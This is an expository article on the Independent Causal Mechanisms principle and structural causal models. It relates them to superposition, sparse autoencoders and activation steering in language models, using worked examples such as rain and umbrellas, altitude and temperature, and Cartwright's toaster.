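# Independent Causal Mechanisms and Isolated Interventions on Neural Network Features

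## Causal models, neural features and isolated interventions

The Independent Causal Mechanisms (ICM) principle is the postulate that the processes producing a system's variables are separate modules, so changing one doesn't change the others, and knowing one gives no information about the others. It is part of causal inference, the study of what happens to a system when someone acts on it. Machine-learning researchers have used the principle to argue that a good learned representation should also be modular. *Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) applied this argument to language models, proposing that the directions along which a model represents concepts should be nearly at right angles to one another, so that an engineer can change one concept without disturbing the rest.

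The proposal joins causal modelling to the study of what goes on inside neural networks, and a reader needs some vocabulary from both.

### Structural causal models

A structural causal model describes a system as a list of assignments, one for each variable:

Xᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Nᵢ)

PAᵢ stands for the parents of Xᵢ, which are its direct causes among the other variables. fᵢ is a function, and Nᵢ is a noise term covering whatever the model leaves out. The noise terms are assumed to be independent of each other. The causal graph has an arrow from each parent to each of its children and cannot contain loops. The sign := means that changing a parent can change its child, but not the other way around.

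Since the noise is random, each assignment amounts to a conditional probability, P(Xᵢ | PAᵢ). This is the causal mechanism of Xᵢ. The product of all the mechanisms is the joint distribution of the system:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | PA₁) × … × P(Xₙ | PAₙ)

Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, call this the causal, or disentangled, factorisation. There are many other ways to factor the same joint distribution, but in this one each factor corresponds to a process that produces a variable.

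In an example with three variables and invented numbers, rain causes both open umbrellas and a wet street. It rains on 30% of days. People have umbrellas open with probability 0.9 when it rains and 0.1 when it does not, and the street is wet with probability 0.95 when it rains and 0.05 when it does not. The umbrella assignment could use a random number between 0 and 1, with umbrellas open if the number is below 0.9 on a rainy day or below 0.1 on a dry one. The probability of rain, open umbrellas and a wet street together is 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.26.

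An intervention replaces one or more assignments and keeps the others. The notation do(umbrellas := open) means that the constant "open" replaces the umbrella assignment. This removes the arrow from rain to umbrellas in the graph and the factor P(umbrellas | rain) from the product. *Reconciling Causality and Statistics* (2020) calls the remaining product, P(rain) × P(wet street | rain), a truncated factorisation.

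| | Chance of rain | Chance of open umbrellas | Chance of a wet street |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody intervenes | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Someone sees open umbrellas | 0.79 | 1 | 0.76 |
| Someone forces umbrellas open | 0.30 | 1 | 0.32 |
| Someone forces rain | 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

Open umbrellas are good evidence of a wet street, but forcing them open doesn't make the street wet, because no arrow leads from the umbrellas to the street. Forcing rain changes both other variables but not their mechanisms. For example, people still open umbrellas with probability 0.9 when it rains. So an intervention can change the values of many variables while changing only one mechanism.

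A hard intervention sets a variable to a constant. A soft intervention instead changes the function or the noise that determines the variable. For example, a shop that hands out free umbrellas might raise the probability of carrying one from 0.9 to 0.97.

The choice of factorisation matters once something changes. If the town's climate shifts so that rain falls on 60% of days, P(rain) changes in the causal factorisation, but the two conditional probabilities stay the same. The same joint distribution can also be written as P(umbrellas) × P(rain | umbrellas) × P(wet street | rain). In this version the shift changes two factors, because the chance of open umbrellas rises from 0.34 to 0.58 and the chance of rain given open umbrellas rises from 0.79 to 0.93. Schölkopf and colleagues call such a factorisation entangled. The causal factorisation cannot be identified from observations of a single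 climate, since both versions fit the data exactly. Identifying it requires assumptions, interventions or data from several settings.

### Activations, features and superposition

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. At each token, every layer of the network computes a list of numbers, called the activation vector, representing the text so far. In a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, the vector that passes from layer to layer is called the residual stream. Miller and colleagues experiment mainly on Gemma 2 2B, a small model with 26 layers and a residual stream of 2,304 numbers.

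The view of the residual stream as a communication channel between layers goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). *Talking Heads* gives evidence for this view from two language models, in which early layers write features into small subspaces of the stream and later layers use them.

What do the 2,304 numbers represent? The usual working answer comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They treat an activation vector as a sum of features, each with its own direction and a strength:

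x = z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + …

Here f₁ is the direction of a concept such as "this text is in French", and z₁ measures how strongly the concept is present. The best-known evidence for such sums comes from word embeddings, which are vectors for single words: "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". Another reason to expect such sums is that a network consists mostly of linear operations, so the next layer can pick out a concept in a single step if the concept lies along a direction.

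Nobody has a satisfactory definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues consider three candidates and tentatively adopt one. Here, a feature means a direction in activation space that researchers take to represent a concept. Whether it does is an empirical question in each case.

The individual coordinates of the residual stream are not special. If we multiply every vector in the stream by an invertible matrix and undo the multiplication in the next weights, we get the same model in different coordinates. Researchers therefore look for directions instead of inspecting the 2,304 coordinates one by one.

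Two directions are orthogonal when they meet at a right angle, or equivalently when their inner product (the sum of the products of matching coordinates) is zero. An n-dimensional space has room for at most n mutually orthogonal directions, but the number of nearly orthogonal directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. In superposition, a network uses this extra room to store more features than it has dimensions, so some of them overlap.

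Elhage and colleagues produced superposition by training tiny networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two opposed pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Rare features seldom occur together, so overlap between them does harm only occasionally. These were toy networks trained on synthetic data, and the researchers say it is very unclear how far the result generalises to real ones.

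*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a smaller example of overlap. Three directions of length one, a, b and c, lie in a plane 120° apart, so the inner product of any two is −½. Each feature is read by taking the inner product of the activation with that feature's direction. If only a is present, with strength 2, the three readings are 2, −1 and −1. The two negative readings are pure cross-talk, and a network can remove them with the common ReLU operation, which sets negative values to zero. If all three features are present with equal strength, the vectors cancel and the activation is zero, so no decoder can distinguish this case from one where no features are present.

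### Sparse autoencoders and steering

In a toy network the feature directions are known. In a trained language model they have to come from an estimate, and the most common tool for it is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The TopK version does it in two lines:

z = TopK(Ex + b_E)

x̂ = Dz + b_D

The encoder matrix E computes one score per dictionary feature from the activation x. TopK then keeps the K largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The feature dictionary D, or decoder, multiplies each remaining score by its feature's direction and adds up the results. The vectors b_E and b_D are offsets, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. Training adjusts E, D and the offsets so that x̂ comes close to x. Older SAEs kept few features active by penalising large scores, which also shrank the scores worth keeping.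 *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) recommends TopK because it avoids that bias and fixes the number of active features. The SAE that Miller and colleagues attached to Gemma has 65,536 features for 2,304 dimensions, about 28 per dimension, and keeps 20 of them at each token.

This can fail with the three directions in the plane. Suppose the dictionary consists of a, b and c, the encoder takes inner products with them, and K is 1. The activation 2a + b then has readings of 1.5 for a, 0 for b and −1.5 for c. The SAE keeps only the 1.5 and returns 1.5a, so it loses b and reduces the coefficient of a from 2 to 1.5. Setting K to 2 would not recover b, because its reading is zero. A trained encoder need not use the same directions as the dictionary and can do better on the inputs that actually occur, but with more features than dimensions no linear encoder can separate every combination.

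Steering means changing a model's behaviour by altering an activation while the model runs. The simplest form adds a multiple of some direction at one layer:

x′ = x + δf

The remaining layers then process x′ in place of x. The direction f is often the difference between the mean activations of two groups of examples, such as prompts with contrasting answers (*Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation*, 2026). It can also come from an SAE. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) runs texts that show a target behaviour, and matched texts that do not, through the SAE. It then selects the features whose average activation differs most between the two groups and uses their columns of D as steering directions. An SAE also makes it possible to swap features by setting the coefficient of one to zero and giving another a chosen value.

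Steering changes no weights, so every later layer computes the same function as before, whether or not the features overlap. In that literal sense, the network's own mechanisms always stay intact. However, adding δa to an activation in the plane raises the reading of a by δ and lowers the readings of b and c by δ/2 each, so an engineer who meant to perform do() on one variable in effect changes three. A change in the reading of one feature that comes from its overlap with another is called interference.

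### What counts as an isolated intervention

An isolated intervention is a change to one feature that alters its own concept and whatever causally depends on that concept, and nothing else.

Miller and colleagues illustrate the idea with a school arithmetic problem. Mike writes a 3-page letter to 2 friends twice a week, and the question is how many pages he writes in a year. The unedited model multiplied 3 by 2, by 2 again and by 52, and answered 624. When they replaced the feature for "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua", the model wrote a solution about Aquaman with the same steps and the same answer.

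The answer should stay at 624 because the writer's name is not among its causes, just as forcing the umbrellas open in the umbrella example leaves the street unchanged. Had the edit changed "3-page" to "5-page", a correct isolated intervention would have produced 1,040, and an unchanged 624 would have been a failure. Judging whether an intervention is isolated therefore requires some view of which concepts depend on which. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that their edit changes no causal ancestor of the answer, so the example cannot show whether an edit passes correctly through a chain of causes.

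Even in this favourable case, some incidental wording changes. The edited solution opens with "If Aquaman writes", where the original simply has Mike writing, and it adds "a total of" before each product. These changes are too minor to matter to most readers, but a strict reading of "nothing else" excludes them. Anyone designing a practical test has to decide how much incidental change to allow.

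### From independent mechanisms to separate edits

The case for nearly orthogonal features is a chain of four claims:

1. The causal mechanisms of the world are independent of each other.
2. A good representation of the world should therefore be modular, with separate parts for separate mechanisms.
3. In a network that represents concepts as directions, modularity should take the form of nearly orthogonal features.
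4. An engineer can therefore change each feature alone.

Each "therefore" needs its own support, and the chain can break at any point while the rest of it holds.

Mechanisms might not be independent for the variables a modeller has chosen. A strong wind makes people close their umbrellas and also dries the street, so it changes two mechanisms of the rain model at once. Adding wind to the graph fixes the model, but a modeller who has not thought of wind will find that the mechanisms are not independent.

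The world could also be modular even if the network isn't. Language models are trained to predict text, and a tangled representation that predicts well satisfies that objective. Schölkopf and colleagues argue for modular representations because a learner in a new environment would have to adapt only a few modules. This makes modular representations desirable, but ordinary training may not produce them.

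Features can be modular without being orthogonal. Two directions 60° apart in a plane overlap heavily, yet a suitable linear readout recovers the strength of each exactly, with no cross-talk. What a later layer picks up therefore depends on its readout directions as well as the angle between the features. Exact linear recovery of every feature becomes impossible only when features outnumber dimensions, as they do in superposition. Even then, an unequal arrangement of the directions may protect the most important features from cross-talk.

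Finally, orthogonal features can have entangled effects. If a later layer multiplies the strengths of two orthogonal features, the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other. A single feature may also feed computations that affect several concepts. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) reports that common SAEs scored well on standard measures of disentanglement, but the scores did not predict how selective steering would be, and steering one feature affected several unrelated concepts. Inner products in the dictionary show whether features are orthogonal, but the features' effects depend on everything the network does afterwards, so testing whether those effects are separate requires an intervention.

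## The Independent Causal Mechanisms principle

Applied to the causal factorisation, the Independent Causal Mechanisms principle becomes two requirements, which Schölkopf and colleagues state separately:

- **Influence:** changing one factor, for example by intervening on its variable, leaves the other factors as they are.
- **Information:** knowing some of the factors tells us nothing about another.

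For a single cause and a single effect, the principle reduces to independence between the cause's distribution and the mechanism that produces the effect. The principle is an assumption about how the factors relate, and it does not follow from having a structural causal model.

It is easy to violate the information requirement by accident. *Causal versions of Maximum Entropy and Principle of Insufficient Reason* (Janzing, 2021) gives an example in which a host invites three people, A, B and C. A and B decide independently whether to come. C phones the host and stays home if both of the others are coming. Someone who first treated all eight combinations as equally likely might, on learning C's rule, exclude the one in which all three come and treat the remaining seven as equally likely. The probability that A and B both come then falls from 1/4 to 1/7, and the probability that A comes from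 1/2 to 3/7. But C's rule has no effect on A or B, so learning it should not change these probabilities. One can avoid this mistake by assigning probabilities to the causes first, with 1/4 for each of the four combinations of A and B, and then using C's rule to determine whether C comes.

### Altitude and temperature

In the standard example, we have the altitude and average annual temperature of every weather station in Austria and Switzerland. The stations are at different heights in the two countries, so P(altitude) differs. But the same physics makes high places cold in both, so P(temperature | altitude) should be nearly the same.

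This example uses invented numbers to show what happens to the reverse factorisation, P(temperature) × P(altitude | temperature). In both countries, temperature equals 12 − 6 × altitude + noise, where altitude is in kilometres and the noise has a standard deviation of 2 degrees. Altitude is normally distributed in each country.

| | Country 1 | Country 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average altitude | 600 m | 1,200 m |
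| Standard deviation of altitude | 400 m | 600 m |
| Expected temperature at 1,000 m | 6 °C | 6 °C |
| Expected altitude of a station at 6 °C | about 840 m | about 1,050 m |

A rule that predicts temperature from altitude carries over from one country to the other, but a rule that predicts altitude from temperature needs refitting because it depends on how common high-altitude weather stations are in each country.

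Marx and Vreeken (2021), in *Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect*, add a thought experiment about interventions. Lifting a city into the air would change its temperature, but turning on the heating everywhere in the city would not change its altitude. The example depends on their condition that the cities lie in one climate zone. A station in Sicily is warmer than an Austrian station at the same height, so both P(altitude) and P(temperature | altitude) would differ between Austria and Italy. Adding latitude to the graph restores a stable mechanism, P(temperature | altitude, latitude), just as adding wind did in the umbrella example.

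### From autonomy in economics to shared information

Economists worried about the influence requirement well before computer scientists did. A government that changes a policy needs to know which of its fitted equations will still hold afterwards. Ragnar Frisch discussed this as the autonomy of an economic relation, which is the degree to which the relation would still hold if other parts of the economy changed. Trygve Haavelmo stated the assumption that changing one structural assignment leaves the others invariant. The economist Kevin Hoover reconstructs Herbert Simon's version of this assumption as a test, in which the true causal order is the one that stays invariant under the right sort of intervention.

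Judea Pearl later made autonomy central to his account of causal graphs. Schölkopf and colleagues recount that it also led him to suggest that methods for discovering causal structure may work best on studies that follow a system over time under slightly varying conditions. An independence between two variables that comes from the causal structure will persist when conditions change, while one that appears by coincidence in a single setting is unlikely to.

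These authors all studied what changes when something else changes. The information requirement came from work on a different problem, that of telling cause from effect in data on two variables. Janzing and Schölkopf had proposed choosing the causal graph whose factors are simplest, an idea they called vague. In *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition* (2008), they gave a reason for it, using a postulate that Jan Lemeire and Erik Dirkx had formulated.

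### Algorithmic independence

Janzing and Schölkopf picture a source that emits values of the cause according to P(X), and a separate machine that turns each value into an effect according to P(Y | X). If a description of one helps us describe the other, the values passing between them cannot explain why, so something must connect the two designs. For instance, the same engineer may have built both.

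Kolmogorov complexity makes "helps us to describe" exact. The complexity K(s) of a string s is the length of the shortest program that prints s on a fixed universal computer. The information that two strings share is the saving from compressing them together:

I(x : y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y)

This equation and the next hold up to a constant that does not depend on the strings. Two long strings can match and still share little information. Suppose two people each write down the same 1,000 binary digits of π. A short program prints these digits, so the match could easily be a coincidence. If the digits had no such short description, collusion would seem certain.

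The postulate, which researchers call the algorithmic independence of conditionals, is that the shortest description of the whole distribution consists of separate shortest descriptions of the mechanisms:

K(P(X₁, …, Xₙ)) = K(P(X₁ | PA₁)) + … + K(P(Xₙ | PAₙ))

Janzing and Schölkopf show with two bell curves how this can reveal a causal direction. Half of a set of stations lie in valleys and half on summits. Valley temperatures are normally distributed around 9 degrees and summit temperatures around 1 degree, both with a standard deviation of 2. In the direction from position to temperature, the source is a fair coin and the machine contains all the numbers, so the two share nothing. In the opposite direction, the source emits temperatures with one peak near 9 and another near 1, and the machine decides between valley and summit with the probability

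P(valley | y) = ½ (1 + tanh(y − 5))

The curve crosses one half at exactly 5 degrees, midway between the peaks of the source. Its steepness also depends on the distance between the peaks and on their width. If temperature were the cause, someone would have had to adjust the machine to match the source. Moving the crossing point to 7 degrees would give a possible system, but its joint distribution would no longer consist of two bell curves. Janzing and Schölkopf therefore reject the hypothesis that temperature causes position, without having to compare it with the alternative.

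The asymmetry is limited. Describing the two factors in the wrong direction takes at most about twice as many bits as describing the two in the right direction, because each of the wrong-direction factors can be computed from the joint distribution.

No program can compute K for every string. If one could, a short program could call it on one string after another, stop at the first string with a complexity above a million bits, and print that string. The short program would then be a description of the string in far fewer than a million bits, which contradicts the string's complexity being above a million.

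A further practical obstacle is that analysts have samples rather than the true distribution. A coin toss also has infinite complexity if its probability of heads is an uncomputable number, even though a coin toss is intuitively simple. Because the constant is unspecified, there is no natural threshold for two particular objects, so Janzing and Schölkopf leave the cut-off to the context.

They also point out that shared information is relative to background knowledge. The genomes of two unrelated people share a great deal of information because both are human. Only information shared beyond the general human pattern is evidence of a closer family relationship.

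The minimum description length approach avoids uncomputability by restricting the programs to a fixed class of models. For each causal direction, it adds the bits needed to describe a model to the bits needed to describe the data given that model, then chooses the direction with the smaller total. Marx and Vreeken prove that, if Kolmogorov complexity measures the lengths, including the bits for the data leads on average to the same decision as the original postulate. Their proof covers distributions with finitely many values and rational probabilities. A practical method still depends on whether its model class can describe the true mechanisms compactly.

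### A computable criterion

*Inferring deterministic causal relations* (Daniušis, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) replaced shared information with a computable correlation. Its method, information-geometric causal inference (IGCI), applies to two variables linked by a noiseless, invertible function, Y = f(X). In the simplest version, both variables range from 0 to 1 and f increases from 0 to 1.

If X is the cause, its density p(x) should have nothing to do with the shape of f. Daniušis and colleagues interpret this as a lack of correlation between p(x) and log f′(x), the logarithm of the function's slope:

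∫ log f′(x) p(x) dx = ∫ log f′(x) dx

In words, the cause does not concentrate its values where the function is steep or where it is flat. The average slope of f is 1, since the function rises by 1 over a distance of 1. The average of the logarithm of the slope is then negative unless f is a straight line. This leads to the criterion

C = ∫ log |f′(x)| p(x) dx

A negative C points to X as the cause, and a positive C points to Y. The estimate of C is the average of log |(yᵢ₊₁ − yᵢ)/(xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ)| over neighbouring pairs of data points, sorted by x.

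If y = x² and x takes the evenly spaced values 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the slopes between neighbouring points are 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75, and their logarithms average −0.22. Calculated from y to x, the average is +0.22. IGCI therefore correctly identifies x as the cause. The values of y cluster near zero, where the inverse function √y is steepest. If y were the cause, this match would be a suspicious coincidence, like the crossing point at 5 degrees.

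IGCI can give the wrong answer when its assumption fails. Suppose x still causes y through y = x², but x has the density 3x², so that most of its values lie where the function is steep. C is then log 2 − 1/3, or about +0.36, and IGCI wrongly identifies y as the cause. Daniušis and colleagues call the justification of their condition "the most delicate part of our theory". They also interpret the condition geometrically, as a form of orthogonality between distributions.

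IGCI also cannot infer the causal direction when the function is a straight line, because C is then zero in both directions. According to *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (2014), it is practical only when the noise is small and the function is sufficiently non-linear. *Justifying Information-Geometric Causal Inference* (2014) describes attempts to extend the theory to noisy relations as preliminary, although Daniušis and colleagues did analyse small amounts of noise and reported strong results on real data from several fields. IGCI detects only one form of dependence between a cause and a mechanism, so a lack of correlation between density and slope does not establish that the cause and the mechanism share no information.

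### Mechanisms as random draws

Statistics defines independence for quantities that vary, but P(altitude) and P(temperature | altitude) are fixed within one country. Both approaches work around this problem. In *Causal de Finetti*, Guo, Tóth and colleagues (2022) let the mechanisms themselves vary. Each environment, such as a country or a hospital, receives its own mechanisms at random, which then generate its data.

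Their starting point is Bruno de Finetti's theorem about exchangeable sequences, in which the order of the records carries no information. Any infinite exchangeable sequence of zeros and ones behaves as if someone had first drawn a hidden parameter and then generated every record independently with that parameter. Guo and colleagues consider pairs (Xₙ, Yₙ) and add a condition: once the first n values of X are known, the next value of X gives no further information about the first n values of Y. Under these two conditions, there are two hidden parameters, θ and ψ, drawn independently of each other, and

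P(x₁, y₁, …, x_N, y_N) = ∫∫ ∏ p(yₙ | xₙ, ψ) p(xₙ | θ) dμ(θ) dν(ψ)

where μ and ν are the distributions from which θ and ψ come. θ governs the cause and ψ governs the mechanism that produces the effect. "Independent mechanisms" now has its ordinary statistical meaning.

In their example, X is a patient's symptom and Y is the doctor's diagnosis. If we know a patient's symptom and want to predict her diagnosis, learning another patient's symptom doesn't help, because it is evidence of which illnesses are going round but not of how the doctor diagnoses. Learning the other patient's diagnosis as well would help, because a symptom paired with its diagnosis is evidence of how the doctor diagnoses.

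Data from many environments can then distinguish "X causes Y" from "Y causes X", but can't distinguish models with a hidden common cause from one another. Guo and colleagues prove the theorem for variables with finitely many values and conjecture that it extends to continuous ones. The theorem doesn't prove that real mechanisms are independent. The independence of θ and ψ follows from the added condition, which a particular set of hospitals may violate. If the hospitals with the sickest patients also hire the most cautious doctors, a new patient's symptom carries information about how the doctors diagnose.

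### Mechanisms, noise and variables

Independence between mechanisms is easy to confuse with independence between noise terms or between the variables themselves. Schölkopf and colleagues warn that neither independent mechanisms nor independent noise terms make the variables statistically independent. A mechanism through which a cause influences its effect will normally make the two dependent. In Country 1 of the example, altitude and temperature have a correlation of −0.77, although the two mechanisms are separate by construction.

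Variables can also be independent because their mechanisms are not. Let T be the outdoor temperature, H the amount of heating in a house and R the room temperature:

H := (20 − T)/2 + noise

R := T + 2H + noise

Each unit of heating warms the room by 2 degrees, and the installer has set the thermostat to supply half a unit for every degree the outdoor temperature is below 20. The heating exactly cancels the effect of the weather, so R stays around 20 and is statistically independent of the outdoor temperature, even though the outdoor temperature affects it along two routes. The cancellation requires the ½ in the first line to match the 2 in the second, so anyone who knows one mechanism can work out part of the other.

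The thermostat example also fails the principle's information requirement but meets its influence requirement in the short run, because breaking the thermostat doesn't change how radiators warm a room. Over a longer period, it may fail the influence requirement too, because if the owner installs stronger radiators, the installer will readjust the thermostat to match.

| System | Independent mechanisms | Independent noise | Independent variables |
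|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude and temperature | Yes | Yes | No |
| Outdoor and room temperature, with a tuned thermostat | No | Yes | Yes |
| Umbrellas and a wet street, with wind left out of the model | No | No | No |

In the last row, the missing wind enters the noise terms of both umbrellas and street, which makes those terms dependent. Schölkopf and colleagues treat independent noise as a special case of independent mechanisms. Dependent noise therefore violates the principle, which can also fail when the noise is independent.

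### Fixed mechanisms, changing values

To follow an intervention down a longer causal chain, extend the weather-station example with the days per year on which snow lies at a station:

temperature := 12 − 6 × altitude + noise

snow days := 90 − 5 × temperature + noise

The table uses an example station at 0.5 km with noise terms of +1 for temperature and +3 for snow. Each row changes one assignment and keeps the others, including their noise.

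| Intervention | Altitude | Temperature | Snow days | Assignment changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 km | 10 °C | 43 | None |
| Lift the station to 1.5 km | 1.5 km | 4 °C | 73 | Altitude |
| Warm the site by 5 degrees | 0.5 km | 15 °C | 18 | Temperature |
| Use snow cannons to reach 60 days | 0.5 km | 10 °C | 60 | Snow days |

Lifting the station changes all three values, but the formulas for temperature and snow stay the same. The snow cannons change only the snow value, because nothing in the model depends on snow. In every row, exactly one mechanism has changed. The number of values that change depends on where the intervened variable is in the graph, and it is not evidence for or against the mechanisms' independence.

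Schölkopf and colleagues extend the influence requirement to unplanned changes. Their sparse mechanism shift hypothesis is that small changes in a distribution usually affect only a few factors of the causal factorisation. Moving from Austria to Switzerland is a sparse shift because it mainly changes P(altitude).

The hypothesis goes beyond the principle, because mechanisms that can change separately might still all change at once, as they would if a war altered trade, wages and prices in the same month. Schölkopf and colleagues therefore write that small changes "tend to" be sparse and "usually" leave some factors alone. How often this holds is an empirical question, and the answer also depends on the variables, as the wind in the umbrella example showed.

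### Do causal systems have to be modular?

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright rejects the idea that all causal systems have separately changeable parts. In *Modularity: It Can—and Generally Does—Fail* (Cartwright, 2001), she distinguishes two ways an effect could vary independently. In the first, someone could replace the law that governs the effect and keep all the other laws. In the second, the effect has a cause of its own that can set it to any value without acting on anything else in the system. Her main argument is against the second kind of independence, for systems of linear, deterministic laws.

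Her example is a toaster. A sensor expands in the heat and touches a plate, which completes a circuit. A magnet then pulls a catch, which releases a lever that pushes up the toast rack. The lever's movement causes the rack's movement and also breaks the circuit. But the rack is bolted to the lever and moves exactly as the lever does, so no cause can move only the rack.

Cartwright argues that treating the bolt as that cause confuses the causes at work inside a toaster with the facts that make it a toaster. Even if we counted the bolt as a cause, it would not vary independently of the other parts, because one design sets the positions of the bolt, the plate and the sensor.

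She argues that universal modularity would have odd consequences. No one could build a bomb that nobody can defuse, or seal a mechanism inside a vacuum so that no one could reach one link of its causal chain without disturbing all of them. If someone did build such a device, a defender of modularity would have to deny that one step inside it causes the next.

Cartwright considers the suggestion that people believe in modularity because they mistake a convenient test for a definition. When each variable has its own private cause, an experimenter can vary that cause and watch what follows. But the experimenter can also measure an effect without a private cause. Suppose a change in some outside factor raises an effect by 5 units, and 2 of those units come through a side route. The route under study then accounts for the other 3. This calculation requires knowing how much the side route contributes,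 but so does the convenient case, where the experimenter has to know that it contributes nothing.

Cartwright's target is similar but not identical to the influence requirement. Her "cause all of its own" corresponds to a freely varying noise term in a structural causal model. The do-operation is closer to her first version, in which someone replaces a law. A defender could say that unscrewing the bolt replaces the rack's assignment and leaves the lever, the magnet and the sensor unchanged. Cartwright doesn't object to talking about alternative laws, but she sees no reason to assume that the right alternative arrangement is always possible. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether an intervention may take the machine apart. Steering a language model does something similar, because the engineer writes in a value that the model's own computation did not produce.

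Daniel Hausman and James Woodward defend the link between causation and modularity by appealing to manipulation. In *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition* (Hausman and Woodward, 1999), they argue for the causal Markov condition, under which a variable is independent of everything except its effects, given its direct causes. In their view, this condition is implicit in the idea that causes can be used to manipulate their effects, so anyone who accepts that idea must also accept the condition.

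A standard challenge to the condition involves by-products. Suppose a factory process yields a chemical on 80% of its runs and a pollutant on exactly the same runs, and is the only cause of both. Given that the process ran, the condition implies that the probability of getting both is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, but the actual probability is 0.8.

Cartwright raised this kind of case, and Hausman and Woodward replied in *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition* (2004). They conceded that her comments had exposed gaps in their argument and rebuilt it, but disputed that the condition typically fails for such by-products. In a companion paper, *Manipulation and the causal Markov condition* (2004), they argued that violations would conflict with widely shared expectations, such as that correlations do not arise spontaneously. On that view, a chemical and a pollutant that always appear together need further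 explanation, such as a step in the process missing from the description.

In *From metaphysics to method*, Cartwright (2007) objects that their proof assumes that any relation which passes a certain test is causal, not that causes can be used to manipulate effects. Someone could accept this premise and still hold that some genuine causes offer no way of manipulating their effects separately.

Her objection is strong against a universal law of modularity but weaker against a working assumption that researchers can check for one system at a time. The researchers who proposed the Independent Causal Mechanisms principle treat it more like such an assumption. Daniušis and colleagues call their version a postulate and admit that it is informal. Janzing also describes independent mechanisms as an informal principle, with several formalisations that capture different aspects of it. Janzing and Schölkopf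 considered deriving the principle from the rule that shared information requires a common past, but they saw that this would be circular because they had used independent mechanisms to derive that rule, so they adopted the principle as a first principle instead.

They explain violations of the principle, where two mechanisms share information, by inferring that the model is missing a causal link. This makes the principle hard to refute in general. The inference is sensible for the toaster, whose parts fit each other because one designer planned them together, and Cartwright could accept that explanation. A trained neural network is similar. Training adjusts all its weights together to reduce a single measure of error, so the weights of one layer may well carry information about those of the next.

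## From independent mechanisms to disentangled representations

The rain model starts from variables that someone has already chosen. A camera or a collection of text supplies only pixels or words. Schölkopf and colleagues write the link between the two as

X = G(S₁, …, Sₙ)

Causal representation learning tries to recover causal variables S₁ to Sₙ, such as the position of a hand, and their mechanisms from an observation X. The mixing function G, which is usually non-linear, turns the variables into X.

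In their illustration, a finger moves and a cube falls. The only causal variables that change are the positions of the finger and the cube, but many pixels change. If the lighting changes, every pixel may change.

The argument for modular representations combines the independence of mechanisms with the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, which holds that a new environment usually differs from the old one in only a few mechanisms. If so, a representation with a separate part for each mechanism needs updating only in the parts whose mechanisms changed. A learner can reuse the rest and should need fewer examples to adapt. For example, a visual system could keep one set of face recognisers and compensate for the lighting separately, instead of learning a new set for every level of brightness.

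The same separation should help with deliberate edits. If brightness has its own coordinate, an engineer can change it without changing the faces.

The argument depends on several premises, and most of them are empirical:

| Premise | Kind of claim | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| A few causal variables produce the observations | Modelling choice | Another task may need finer or coarser variables |
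| Environments differ in few mechanisms at a time | Empirical | A robot moves to a building with new lighting, new objects and a new floor |
| The observations contain enough information to recover the variables | Empirical | One object hides another |
| The learner has to adapt with little new data | Empirical | The environment stays the same, or new data are plentiful |
| Training produces the modular representation | Partly mathematical, partly empirical | A tangled representation fits the data equally well |

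Schölkopf and colleagues say a model should have corresponding modules "if the world is indeed modular". Goyal and Bengio (2020), in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, also propose building several assumptions into learning systems, including that changes are sparse and local. They add that even good assumptions of this kind may help less when datasets are very large. This weakens the argument that modules would help language models learn faster, since their training datasets are enormous, but not the argument that modules would make them easier to edit.

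### Three meanings of "disentangled"

Researchers use "disentangled" for at least three properties of a representation:

- Its coordinates are statistically independent.
- Each coordinate responds to only one underlying factor.
- Changing one factor changes only that factor's coordinate.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, note that no formal definition of disentanglement is widely accepted. They work from the intuition that a change in one factor should change one coordinate of the representation.

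An example with correlated factors shows how the meanings differ. *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms* (Suter, Miladinović and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot that handles 3D-printed objects, where the printers can make some shapes only in certain colours. In a version with invented numbers, two printers each make half of the objects, and each chooses shape and colour independently. The first makes cubes 90% of the time and balls otherwise, and it uses red plastic 90% of the time and blue otherwise. The second makes the same shapes and uses the same colours, but only 10% of its objects are cubes and only 10% are red.

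| | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Cube | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| Ball | 0.09 | 0.41 |

The obvious representation has one coordinate for shape and one for colour. These coordinates are statistically dependent, since 82% of cubes are red but only 18% of balls are. Even so, painting an object changes its colour without changing its shape.

Another representation records the shape and whether the object has the usual colour for its shape, which is red for cubes and blue for balls. Among both cubes and balls, 82% have their usual colour, so the two coordinates are statistically independent. But the second coordinate depends on both shape and colour, so replacing a red cube with a red ball changes both coordinates. Editing only the shape coordinate turns a red cube into a blue ball, because "usual colour" stays at yes.

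| Representation | Independent coordinates | One factor per coordinate | Changing one factor changes one coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shape and "usual colour" | Yes | No | No |
| Altitude and temperature | No | Yes | No |

In the last row, lifting a weather station changes its temperature too, which the definition of an isolated intervention allows.

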